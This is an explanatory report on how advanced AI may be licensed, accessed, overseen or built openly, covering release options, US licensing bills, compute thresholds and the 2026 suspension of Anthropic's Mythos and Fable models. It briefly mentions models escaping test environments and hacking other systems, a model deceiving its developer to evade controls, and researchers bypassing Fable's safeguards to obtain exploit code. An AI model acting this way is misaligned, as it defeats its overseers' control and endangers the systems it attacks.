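# Who May Build and Use Advanced AI: Licensing, Regulated Access, Participatory Oversight and Permissionless Building

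## What does it mean to open up AI, and what are the four models?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems today are general-purpose models, programs that are trained on very large amounts of data and can write, code, answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Few organisations have the hardware, data and expertise to train one, but using a finished one takes much less. This raises the question of who outside those organisations may use such a model, who may alter it or build another, and who has a say in these decisions.

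Societies can decide who may build and use advanced AI in at least four ways. Under *licensing*, the law forbids training, deploying or publishing certain models without government permission. Under *regulated access*, the provider keeps the model on its own servers, and rules decide who may use which capabilities. Under *participatory oversight*, members of the public or affected groups help set or enforce the rules. Under *permissionless building*, anyone may develop, modify and publish AI without prior approval, and the law deals with harms afterwards.

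Public debate mostly uses two simpler terms, "open" and "closed". These terms are too coarse, because an AI system has several parts and its developer can share some while keeping others.

### The parts of an AI system

Training code runs on specialised chips and processes large amounts of data to produce a model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. The weights fit into an architecture, which is the structure of the calculation. Providers usually add a system prompt, a standing text instruction placed before the user's input. When someone sends a request, filters check it, separate inference code runs the model to produce an answer, and the system logs the exchange. The user sees only the app or chat window.

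*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) sorts these elements into eight components: computing power ("compute"), data, source code, model weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application layer, and human labour. It includes labour because visas, non-compete clauses and hiring practices determine who can work on frontier models.

Each component can be open to a different degree. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. ImageNet, a database of labelled pictures, is free for non-commercial use only. Most leading developers keep their training data private because of copyright suits, privacy and competition, which are not their reasons for withholding weights. As a result, some developers release odd combinations of components. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude models but not their weights, code or training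 data. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights and inference code of its R1 model for anyone to use, but withheld the training data and training code.

Publishing a system prompt is a meaningful concession because the prompt can greatly change how a model behaves. Nobel and colleagues recall that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used the prompt to tell its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". Two products with identical weights can also behave very differently because their providers have added different filters and interfaces.

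A closed component can also make an open one less useful. Weights are of little use to someone who cannot run them, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates of the hardware required. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large downloadable model, needed at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips in a reduced-precision form, and twelve at its original precision with the longest inputs it accepts. At early 2025 prices, the chips alone cost $200,000 to $300,000, and those for DeepSeek v3 cost $256,000. These sums overstate the barrier somewhat, since people can rent chips or pay a hosting company per use, and smaller models trained to imitate a large one can run on a personal computer. Still, for most people a closed model with a free chat window is easier to use than an open one that needs this much hardware. The paper therefore distinguishes *availability*, whether a developer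 has released a component, from *access*, whether a given person can use it.

### From internal use to full release

The usual map of release options comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. It has six levels.

At the closed end, nobody outside the developer can use the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Next is staged release, in which the developer releases a model in steps over time. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, studying possible harms in between. With hosted access, the company runs the model on its own servers and people use it through a website or app, as with ChatGPT. Access through an application programming interface (API) lets outside software call the model directly and sometimes lets customers fine-tune it (adapt it with further training), while the company can still log activity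 and cap usage. With a downloadable model, users have their own copy of the weights. A fully open release adds the training data, code and documentation. Solaiman's main example is BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than 1,000 researchers built in public.

A developer can also restrict hosted, API or download access to selected people. This works much better for services than for downloads. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers case by case, and a week later they were on a file-sharing network, as Seger, Ovadya and colleagues recount in *Democratising AI* (2023).

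As a rough rule, a developer can withdraw access to a model it hosts but cannot recall copies of the weights. A company that hosts its model can expel a user, tighten a filter, or switch the model off. It can do none of this to copies on other people's machines. It can publish a repaired version, but the repair helps only where others install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the field, since a developer can open a closed model at any later date but nobody can close an open one. A company can still keep its later models closed. xAI kept the weights of Grok 4.1 private after publishing those of Grok 1, though the Grok 1 weights remain in circulation.

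The rule also covers training data and code, which are just as hard to call back as weights once they are public. Withdrawing a service does not undo everything, because users keep the outputs they have already collected. Those outputs can help train another model by imitation, a technique known as distillation.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that each check before an open-weight release matters more because the release is irreversible and no later check can make up for it. This is a reason for care, and perhaps for delay, but it doesn't settle whether to release. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, weigh the permanence of release against benefits that also depend on people holding the weights. Outside researchers can inspect a model's internals, and a hospital or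 a ministry can run it without sending its data abroad. The marginal risk of a release, meaning the danger it adds to what people could already do, is an empirical question.

### Open weights and open source

People often call any downloadable model "open source". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that this usage covers the two most open levels on Solaiman's range, downloadable and fully open, which differ greatly in what developers release.

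An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Open source is a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written a definition for AI. It requires four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it. People need the right materials to exercise these freedoms, so the developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the developer cannot share the data itself, a full description is enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records continuing disagreement over which components a developer must release and whether a model with any restrictions on use can be called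 open source.

A model can fail to meet the open source definition because of its licence terms or because parts are missing. Meta calls its Llama models open source, but they fail the "any purpose" test because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence from Meta, and an acceptable use policy prohibits a list of purposes. DeepSeek's R1 has a permissive licence but fails because its training data and code are missing. Nobel and colleagues surveyed ten prominent models, six of them with public weights, and found that none fully met the definition, though Nvidia's Nemotron-4 came closest.

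Critics call the loose use of the "open" label "openwashing" because the company gets the reputation, and sometimes lighter regulation, without the disclosure. The complaint is fair but can be overstated, since even partly open resources can cut costs, build skills and transfer technology to firms outside the leading few (Foster, 2025, *Openness in AI and downstream governance*). How much the missing parts matter depends on what people want openness for. Those who want to run or modify a model can do much of what they want with the weights and suitable hardware, but they would need to see the training data to check whether it included illegal images.

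### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

A similar slackness surrounds the claim that open release "democratises" AI. Seger and colleagues found companies using the phrase for four different aims:

- *Use*: more people can benefit from AI tools.
- *Development*: more people can help to design, build and adapt them.
- *Profits*: the money that AI earns reaches more people, for instance through taxes or through a pledge by companies to give away part of any enormous windfall.
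- *Governance*: more people have influence over the decisions about the other three.

These forms of democratisation can conflict. For example, few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using an AI tool for discovering drugs, but someone could use it to find new poisons. A society might sensibly restrict the tool to certain laboratories and make the resulting medicines available to all, which would spread the benefits of AI while limiting its use. Similarly, if the public chooses through a fair process to restrict a model, democratic governance makes development less democratised.

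Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because wider use, development or profit is good only to the extent that it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. They recommend that people who just mean "make it available to everyone" use the plainer phrase "broad accessibility". Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that democratising AI effectively requires democratic governance.

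Defenders of open release reply that spreading the weights also spreads the power to govern. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, justified publishing his company's models by arguing that no "centralised, unelected entity" should control such powerful technology. Tse and colleagues likewise count decentralised governance among the benefits of open weights. This argument has some merit, since a user who holds the weights no longer depends on the company's permission. But one unelected company made the decision to publish, and that decision bound everyone, including people who would have voted against it. Democratic control is also difficult, because a release has effects worldwide and no worldwide electorate exists. Seger and colleagues concede that existing democratic institutions stop at national borders and that volunteers who turn up to a consultation have only a weak claim to speak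 for others. They put more hope in assemblies whose members are chosen by lottery to mirror the population.

### The four models compared

The same questions apply to all four models: who decides, what they decide about, whether they decide before or after release, and who bears the burden of proof.

| Model | Who decides? | When? | About what? | Who bears the burden of proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
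| Licensing | A public authority | Before training, deployment or publication | Whether a developer or model may go ahead | The developer, who must show adequate safety |
| Regulated access | The provider, under its own rules or the state's | Before a user gets in, and throughout use | Which users get which capabilities | The user, who must show that they qualify |
| Participatory oversight | Members of the public or affected groups, alone or alongside officials and companies | Before or after release | The rules themselves: acceptable risks, uses and values | Whoever the participants choose |
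| Permissionless building | Each developer and user; courts and regulators once harm occurs | After release | Particular harms and who must answer for them | Whoever alleges harm or wants a restriction |

People probably disagree most about who should bear the burden of proof. Somebody usually has to act before there is much evidence about a new model's dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", because rules made early may be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for more evidence may let serious harm happen first. When neither side can prove much, the side with the burden loses, so a model whose safety is in doubt stays unreleased under licensing but is released under permissionless building.

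The models also differ in how compatible they are with open weights. Regulated access cannot work for a capability that people can already download. Licensing could permit an open-weight release, though a licence that required the developer to monitor or recall the model would in practice forbid one. Permissionless building allows open weights by default. Courts can then fine a developer or jail a criminal, but they cannot recall the released weights.

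Participatory oversight differs from the other three models because it defines who should decide but leaves the decision open. A citizens' assembly could vote for any of the other three. Seger and colleagues imagine one such outcome, in which a democratic process licenses particular organisations to use or study a high-risk system for the public's benefit. That would combine participatory oversight, licensing and regulated access.

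The four models are ideal types, deliberately simplified cases that make real arrangements easier to compare. They are not an established legal classification, and real arrangements commonly mix them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI across the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how a developer should release an advanced model openly. Llama, for example, combines features of different models, because Meta published the weights without needing a government licence but wrote private rules about who may use them and for what.

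## How would a licence for frontier AI work?

A licence reverses the usual legal rule that people may do whatever the law does not forbid. The developer of a frontier model would need a public authority's permission before going ahead, as a drug company does before it sells a new medicine. To set up such a system, a legislature has to decide which developers or models need permission, what developers must submit, who tests the model and what result counts as a pass. It also has to decide how the authority monitors the model afterwards and when it may withdraw permission. By early December 2026 the US Congress had not passed a licensing law for frontier AI, but it had several bills and drafts that would settle these points in different ways.

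### The 2023 case for licensing

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take a licence away from a company that broke its safety standards. For example, he suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. He also wanted independent experts to audit the results.

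Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the fuller argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They started from three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after release, when users find new ways to prompt or extend a model. Developers do not know how to make a released model reliably refuse harmful requests. Capabilities also spread quickly, through theft, imitation or open publication. If so, a government that waits for proof of harm will act only after many people already have the capability. The group therefore called for safety standards, registration and reporting so officials could see what companies were building, and some means of enforcement. Licensing was the strongest means they discussed.

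Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing, turned the idea into a legislative framework. According to the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit them. In September 2025 the two senators proposed a bill that would keep an advanced model out of interstate and foreign commerce until its developer joined a federal evaluation programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would put the Secretary of Energy in charge of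 the programme.

By then most of Washington had lost interest in licensing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, recounts that the federal government opposed even the states' attempts to regulate frontier models because it worried about slowing AI development. Altman told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Opinion shifted again after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented cyber capabilities, in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes how officials who had dismissed such risks for months changed their position. By October the administration was running what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls a "de facto" licensing system, which no statute authorised.

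### The bills before Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three most serious federal proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on December 3, would create a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would require models to meet safety standards written by the government. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation regime and give the government power to block a dangerous model.

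FRONTIER has changed the most. It began as the section on frontier models in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced that section as a separate bill on July 23, 2026, seven weeks after the draft appeared, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. It would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a strong security programme, according to a company spokesperson quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). These duties resemble those in the congressional bills. The main difference is that the government could stop a release only by convincing a court that the model posed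 an imminent catastrophic risk, with the threshold for a catastrophe set at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent evaluators, who need no licence |
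| What must a developer have before release? | Government approval | A model that meets government safety standards | No binding federal safety standard to meet | No government approval |
| How can the government stop a model? | It withholds approval | The Commerce Secretary blocks release | It uses a power to block dangerous models | It proves an imminent catastrophic risk in court |
| What happens to state laws? | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Federal law overrides some |

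The last row marks a change in what Congress might accept. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September draft from Senate negotiators also included a power to block unsafe models but would have overridden state AI laws. Bullock had thought the Great American AI Act was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. Anthropic drew similar criticism for its leaked bill and said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

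### Who needs a licence

A licensing law needs a trigger that a company can check before anyone knows how dangerous its model is. Legislators most often use the amount of computation in training, which they count in operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. For a standard language model, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights the model uses for each piece of text, and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and below the 10^26 at which California's law starts to apply. The same model is therefore a frontier model in Brussels and an ordinary one in Sacramento.

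A developer can work out this number before training begins, which makes it easy to administer, but it is only a proxy for danger. The law firm King & Spalding explains in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would instead define a frontier model by its capabilities. That could cover a model that is cheap to train but has dangerous capabilities. However, someone would have to test a model to find out whether the testing rules apply to it.

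Other triggers depend on the company's size. California places its heavier duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Great American AI Act draft would have counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version of FRONTIER combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with tiers based on spending on AI research and development. A company in a higher tier had to meet every duty of the tiers below.

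The law can regulate models, uses or companies, a distinction Ball and Ramakrishnan draw in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). A rule about uses, such as one on AI in hiring, reaches many ordinary businesses but misses dangers that arise inside a laboratory, such as the theft of model weights. A rule about models depends on a technical threshold that new training methods can quickly make obsolete. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the few companies that spend the most on frontier research, because a company's security, testing and internal practices affect the risk of everything it builds. This approach would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model.

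A licence can cover a company or an individual model. A company licence resembles a bank charter in that it lasts for years, and inspectors check that the holder still deserves it. The 2023 Blumenthal-Hawley framework mostly took this approach. Under MONITOR, the developer would need government approval for each new model. SAFE combines the two approaches, since evaluators would work inside the company and also test each model.

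### What the developer submits, and who checks it

An application would probably begin with a safety framework, in which the developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The SAFE outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) would require such frameworks, along with incident reports and other transparency measures. Because the company writes these documents itself, they are weak evidence on their own, so someone outside the company also has to test the model.

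MONITOR and FRONTIER would give this work to independent verification organisations, private bodies that audit developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would license these organisations under the July version of FRONTIER. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this approach, argues that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of verifiers, accountable for real outcomes, could keep up.

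I see no reason to assume that competition will reward strictness.

A developer that chooses and pays its own verifier has a motive to pick a lenient one, and verifiers have a motive to be lenient if they want repeat business. The July bill would have partly addressed this danger by requiring the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report every year on the verifiers' independence from the AI industry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

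SAFE would instead put government evaluators inside the companies, much as bank supervisors station examiners at the largest banks. An evaluator on the premises can see a model while it is still changing and can ask the engineers about a strange result. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, officials might test their models faster and more independently than a private testing industry, which does not yet exist. The drawback is that evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its outlook.

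Industry groups also object to outside auditors on confidentiality grounds. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, warns in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that FRONTIER's audits and data-sharing duties could expose trade secrets and private records. Secrecy rules and secure facilities can reduce that risk but not remove it, because a useful test of a frontier model requires access to valuable information.

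When a model is tested matters as much as who tests it. Under SAFE, evaluators would test a model both before its developer used it internally and before its release. Jacobs points to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late for an incident during testing. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act can cover models that a company never releases publicly, so European law may already apply to some of these cases.

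Warner's bill would make testing mandatory without requiring a licence. The government would get access to frontier models, and the director of the National Security Agency would share guidance with their developers. The developers could release the models without approval and would not have to fix any problems the testers found.

### The standard and the burden of proof

No test can show that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so the authority has to decide how much doubt it will accept. The law also has to specify whether the authority should grant or refuse a licence when doubt remains.

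Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that runs power stations. Testers disagree about whether it could carry out a whole attack, but their best estimate is that releasing it would create a one-in-five chance of an attack that causes $2 billion in damage.

Under MONITOR the developer would need approval, and officials would refuse it if they wanted to be 95 per cent sure that no such attack would follow. The developer could add safeguards and apply again, but could not release the model in the meantime. Under SAFE the outcome would depend first on what the government's standard required for this capability, and the Commerce Secretary could block the model if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. Under FRONTIER the developer would face the verifiers' findings but no binding safety standard, so the release would go ahead unless the government used its power to block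 it.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to go to court to stop the release. If the judge applied the ordinary test in American civil cases, that a claim must be more likely true than not, a one-in-five chance would fall far short. The government would also struggle to show that the attack was imminent when nobody had yet planned it. The model would therefore be released, even though the same evidence kept it back under MONITOR.

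The two rules lead to the same decision on models that are almost certainly safe or almost certainly catastrophic, but to different decisions on any model whose chance of causing the attack is between 5 and 50 per cent. A new and poorly understood model may well fall in that range.

The better rule depends on how much a delay costs. Holding the model back is worthwhile if the expected harm, meaning its probability multiplied by its size, exceeds the benefits people lose by waiting. Here the expected harm is one-fifth of $2 billion, or $400 million. If delay costs $100 million, the licence is better. If defenders urgently need the model to repair the same flaws, and delay costs them $1 billion, the court rule is better. The case for licensing is therefore strongest for harms that are very large or irreversible, and weaker for those that society can absorb and repair.

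Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. One reason to involve judges is that an official with broad power to block models could use it to punish a disfavoured company. But a court can guard against such abuse without putting the whole burden of proof on the government. For example, a law could let the regulator stop a release first and give the developer a quick appeal.

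### Watching the model and withdrawing permission

A licence is based on what testers knew when it was granted. Users later find new ways to use the model, and developers connect it to new tools. The licence therefore needs to impose continuing duties, and the 2023 framework already included incident reports and audits for this purpose.

Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer that breached those duties could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, so one violation that lasted a year could cost about $365 million. The federal Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could bring cases. The same version would have allowed the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a developer's activities when a catastrophic risk was imminent.

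Such emergency powers are much harder to use than to draft. A company that has built its model into hospital software, for instance, cannot safely switch it off without a plan for the hospitals. In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the Bureau of AI sensibly asks what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order one, and whether anyone has tested the procedure.

SAFE would regulate more than individual models. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers address a gap in licensing one model at a time, where a company could pass every test and still move too fast for the testers to keep up. However, although the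 Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Withdrawing permission does little about published weights, because nobody can recall them. The authority can still punish the company and stop its later releases.

### Disclosure without permission

The frontier laws now in force mostly rely on disclosure. The AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

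California's SB 53 is the model for much of this. In July 2025, State Senator Scott Wiener expanded the bill into a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies, following the "trust, but verify" approach of the governor's expert group (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can fine a company for breaking its published promises, but it cannot block a release because those promises were too weak.

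The state laws and the draft Great American AI Act define an incident differently. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, but also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. The draft does not require actual harm, but it leaves out this kind of deception. Each definition would miss some warnings that a licensing authority would want to see.

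The EU's AI Act requires more than disclosure but does not require a licence. A provider whose model is trained with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The provider does not have to wait for approval, but the Commission can fine it for breaking the rules and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. The burden is therefore split between the developer, which must show that it has met these duties, and the regulator, which must act to stop a release. The Commission's powers are considerable on paper, but Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports growing doubts about whether regulators have the resources to use them.

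Some people prefer disclosure on principle. Dean Ball's model statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), would combine transparency with the common law, under which courts decide who must pay for harm. It would also set a three-year national learning period to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state rules. Disclosure costs less than licensing and produces evidence that later rules can use, but it does little to stop a company from releasing a model whose dangers it has honestly reported. California may be moving beyond disclosure, as it published recommendations for mandatory baseline standards in November 2026.

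### Ignorant regulators, ageing thresholds and capture

Critics say officials know too little to judge frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology found this problem even in a proposal for mandatory tests that could not block a release. Such a requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. The shortage matters more under a licence, because an overworked authority must either approve models it has not understood or delay harmless ones.

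Officials know little about frontier AI partly because companies have not had to show them much. Evaluators embedded in the companies would learn more, and a government that licenses five companies needs far fewer experts than one that supervises every user. But even with access, officials would lack a science for measuring these systems, because nobody has developed one yet. Their lack of expertise is therefore a stronger argument against fixing detailed safety standards in law than against giving them a right to inspect.

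Thresholds also go out of date. R1 was built on DeepSeek v3, which uses about 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training v3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one, yet R1 came close to the best models of early 2025. As training methods improve, more such models will fall below any fixed threshold, while cheaper chips will lead more harmless models to exceed it.

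Legislators can let a regulator change the threshold. The European Commission, for example, can change its threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A threshold based on spending may last longer because it tracks the leading companies, though it would exempt a rival that imitated them cheaply. A threshold is probably best used as a first filter, with the regulator able to add models that tests show to be dangerous. Smaller developers could then not be sure in advance that they would be exempt.

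Anderljung and colleagues themselves raised the worry about regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to control the rules. Large companies may welcome costly licences that smaller rivals cannot afford, and OpenAI has faced this suspicion since its 2023 proposal. They may also press for rules too weak to restrain them, which is how Hashim reads Anthropic's draft. Such suspicions are a reason to look closely at who bears a proposal's costs, though they do not refute it.

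FRONTIER's supporters say its spending thresholds address the first danger. They argue in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that the thresholds leave smaller innovators free to build instead of dealing with federal paperwork. The thresholds protect a start-up only until it grows large enough to compete at the frontier. The better protections against weak rules are government testers who do not depend on the companies for income, published reasons for each decision, and state laws that remain in force if the federal regulator grows too friendly with the companies.

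### Who answers for a modified open model?

Open-weight developers object that many proposals assume one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards (Slater 2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*). A developer that publishes its weights gives up that control. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter asking for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions on open-weight models. Slater reports that open-source developers in California persuaded legislators to change recent bills by pointing out where the bills did not fit their work.

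A licence can take account of later changes to a model without making the developer control them. Before release, testers can retrain a copy to remove its refusals and improve its dangerous skills, then assess the result. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025. The developer would be responsible for uses and modifications of the weights that were foreseeable at release, but would not have to monitor every copy.

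Liability is harder to settle. According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This rule is fairly clear when a company runs its own model. If someone else has downloaded and retrained the weights, a court must decide whose model it now is and whose intentions count. Permanent liability for the original developer would make open release extremely risky for any company with money to lose. If any modification ended that liability, a trivial change by a user would release the developer from responsibility.

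A licensing system could use the European Commission's threshold for modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, or about 1.3 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B. This rule is clear, but removing a model's safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of that computation, so the people most likely to make a model dangerous would fall below the threshold. A rule based on what the modifier changed would match the danger better but would be harder to apply.

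The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour that would shield developers of open-weight models from some legal risk. It points out that Chinese laboratories already supply the default open-weight models around the world. An American liability rule could stop American companies from releasing open models while users kept downloading Chinese ones. This is a good reason to limit liability, but only for developers who have tested carefully.

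## How has government approval of releases worked in practice?

In June 2026 the United States government forced two advanced models off the market and persuaded the maker of a third to delay its launch. Congress had passed no licensing law, and the president had just signed an order that denied any plan to create a licence. Since 2023, China has reviewed AI chatbots under written rules before their public launch.

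### The June order

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The main change was a shorter period of early government access to new models. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before anyone else received it, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The signed order set the limit at 30 days.

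Several agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners". These partners would get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

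The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners' head start may last. A developer that took part could therefore wait well over a month before selling its model to the public. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous because of its knowledge of biology could fall outside it.

One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Another states that the order gives no one a right they could enforce against the government in court. The second clause is standard in executive orders, but here it means that a developer that disliked how officials handled its model could not sue them for departing from the order.

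Lawyers doubted from the start that the scheme would stay optional. Ropes & Gray (2026) called it voluntary in form but said it created a substantial process for reviewing models before release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues noted in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order sets no penalty for companies that stay out, though they might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Ten days later, the government took a much stronger measure.

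### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer restrictions, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive security work.

On June 12 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

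The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified a number of software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

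Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check. If the claim is right, this bypass added almost no risk. The government could still have had a reason to act quickly, since officials who learn of one flaw in a safeguard cannot immediately know whether it leads to a bigger one. That would justify a short pause to check, but not a rule based on nationality, which barred a Canadian hospital from using the model while leaving an American criminal legally free to use it.

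Officials and their critics also disagreed about what led to the decision. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would not confirm this to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision was based on a risk evaluation and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, because the rules did not require it.

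### How the models came back

The government restored access in two steps. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable was publicly available again the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

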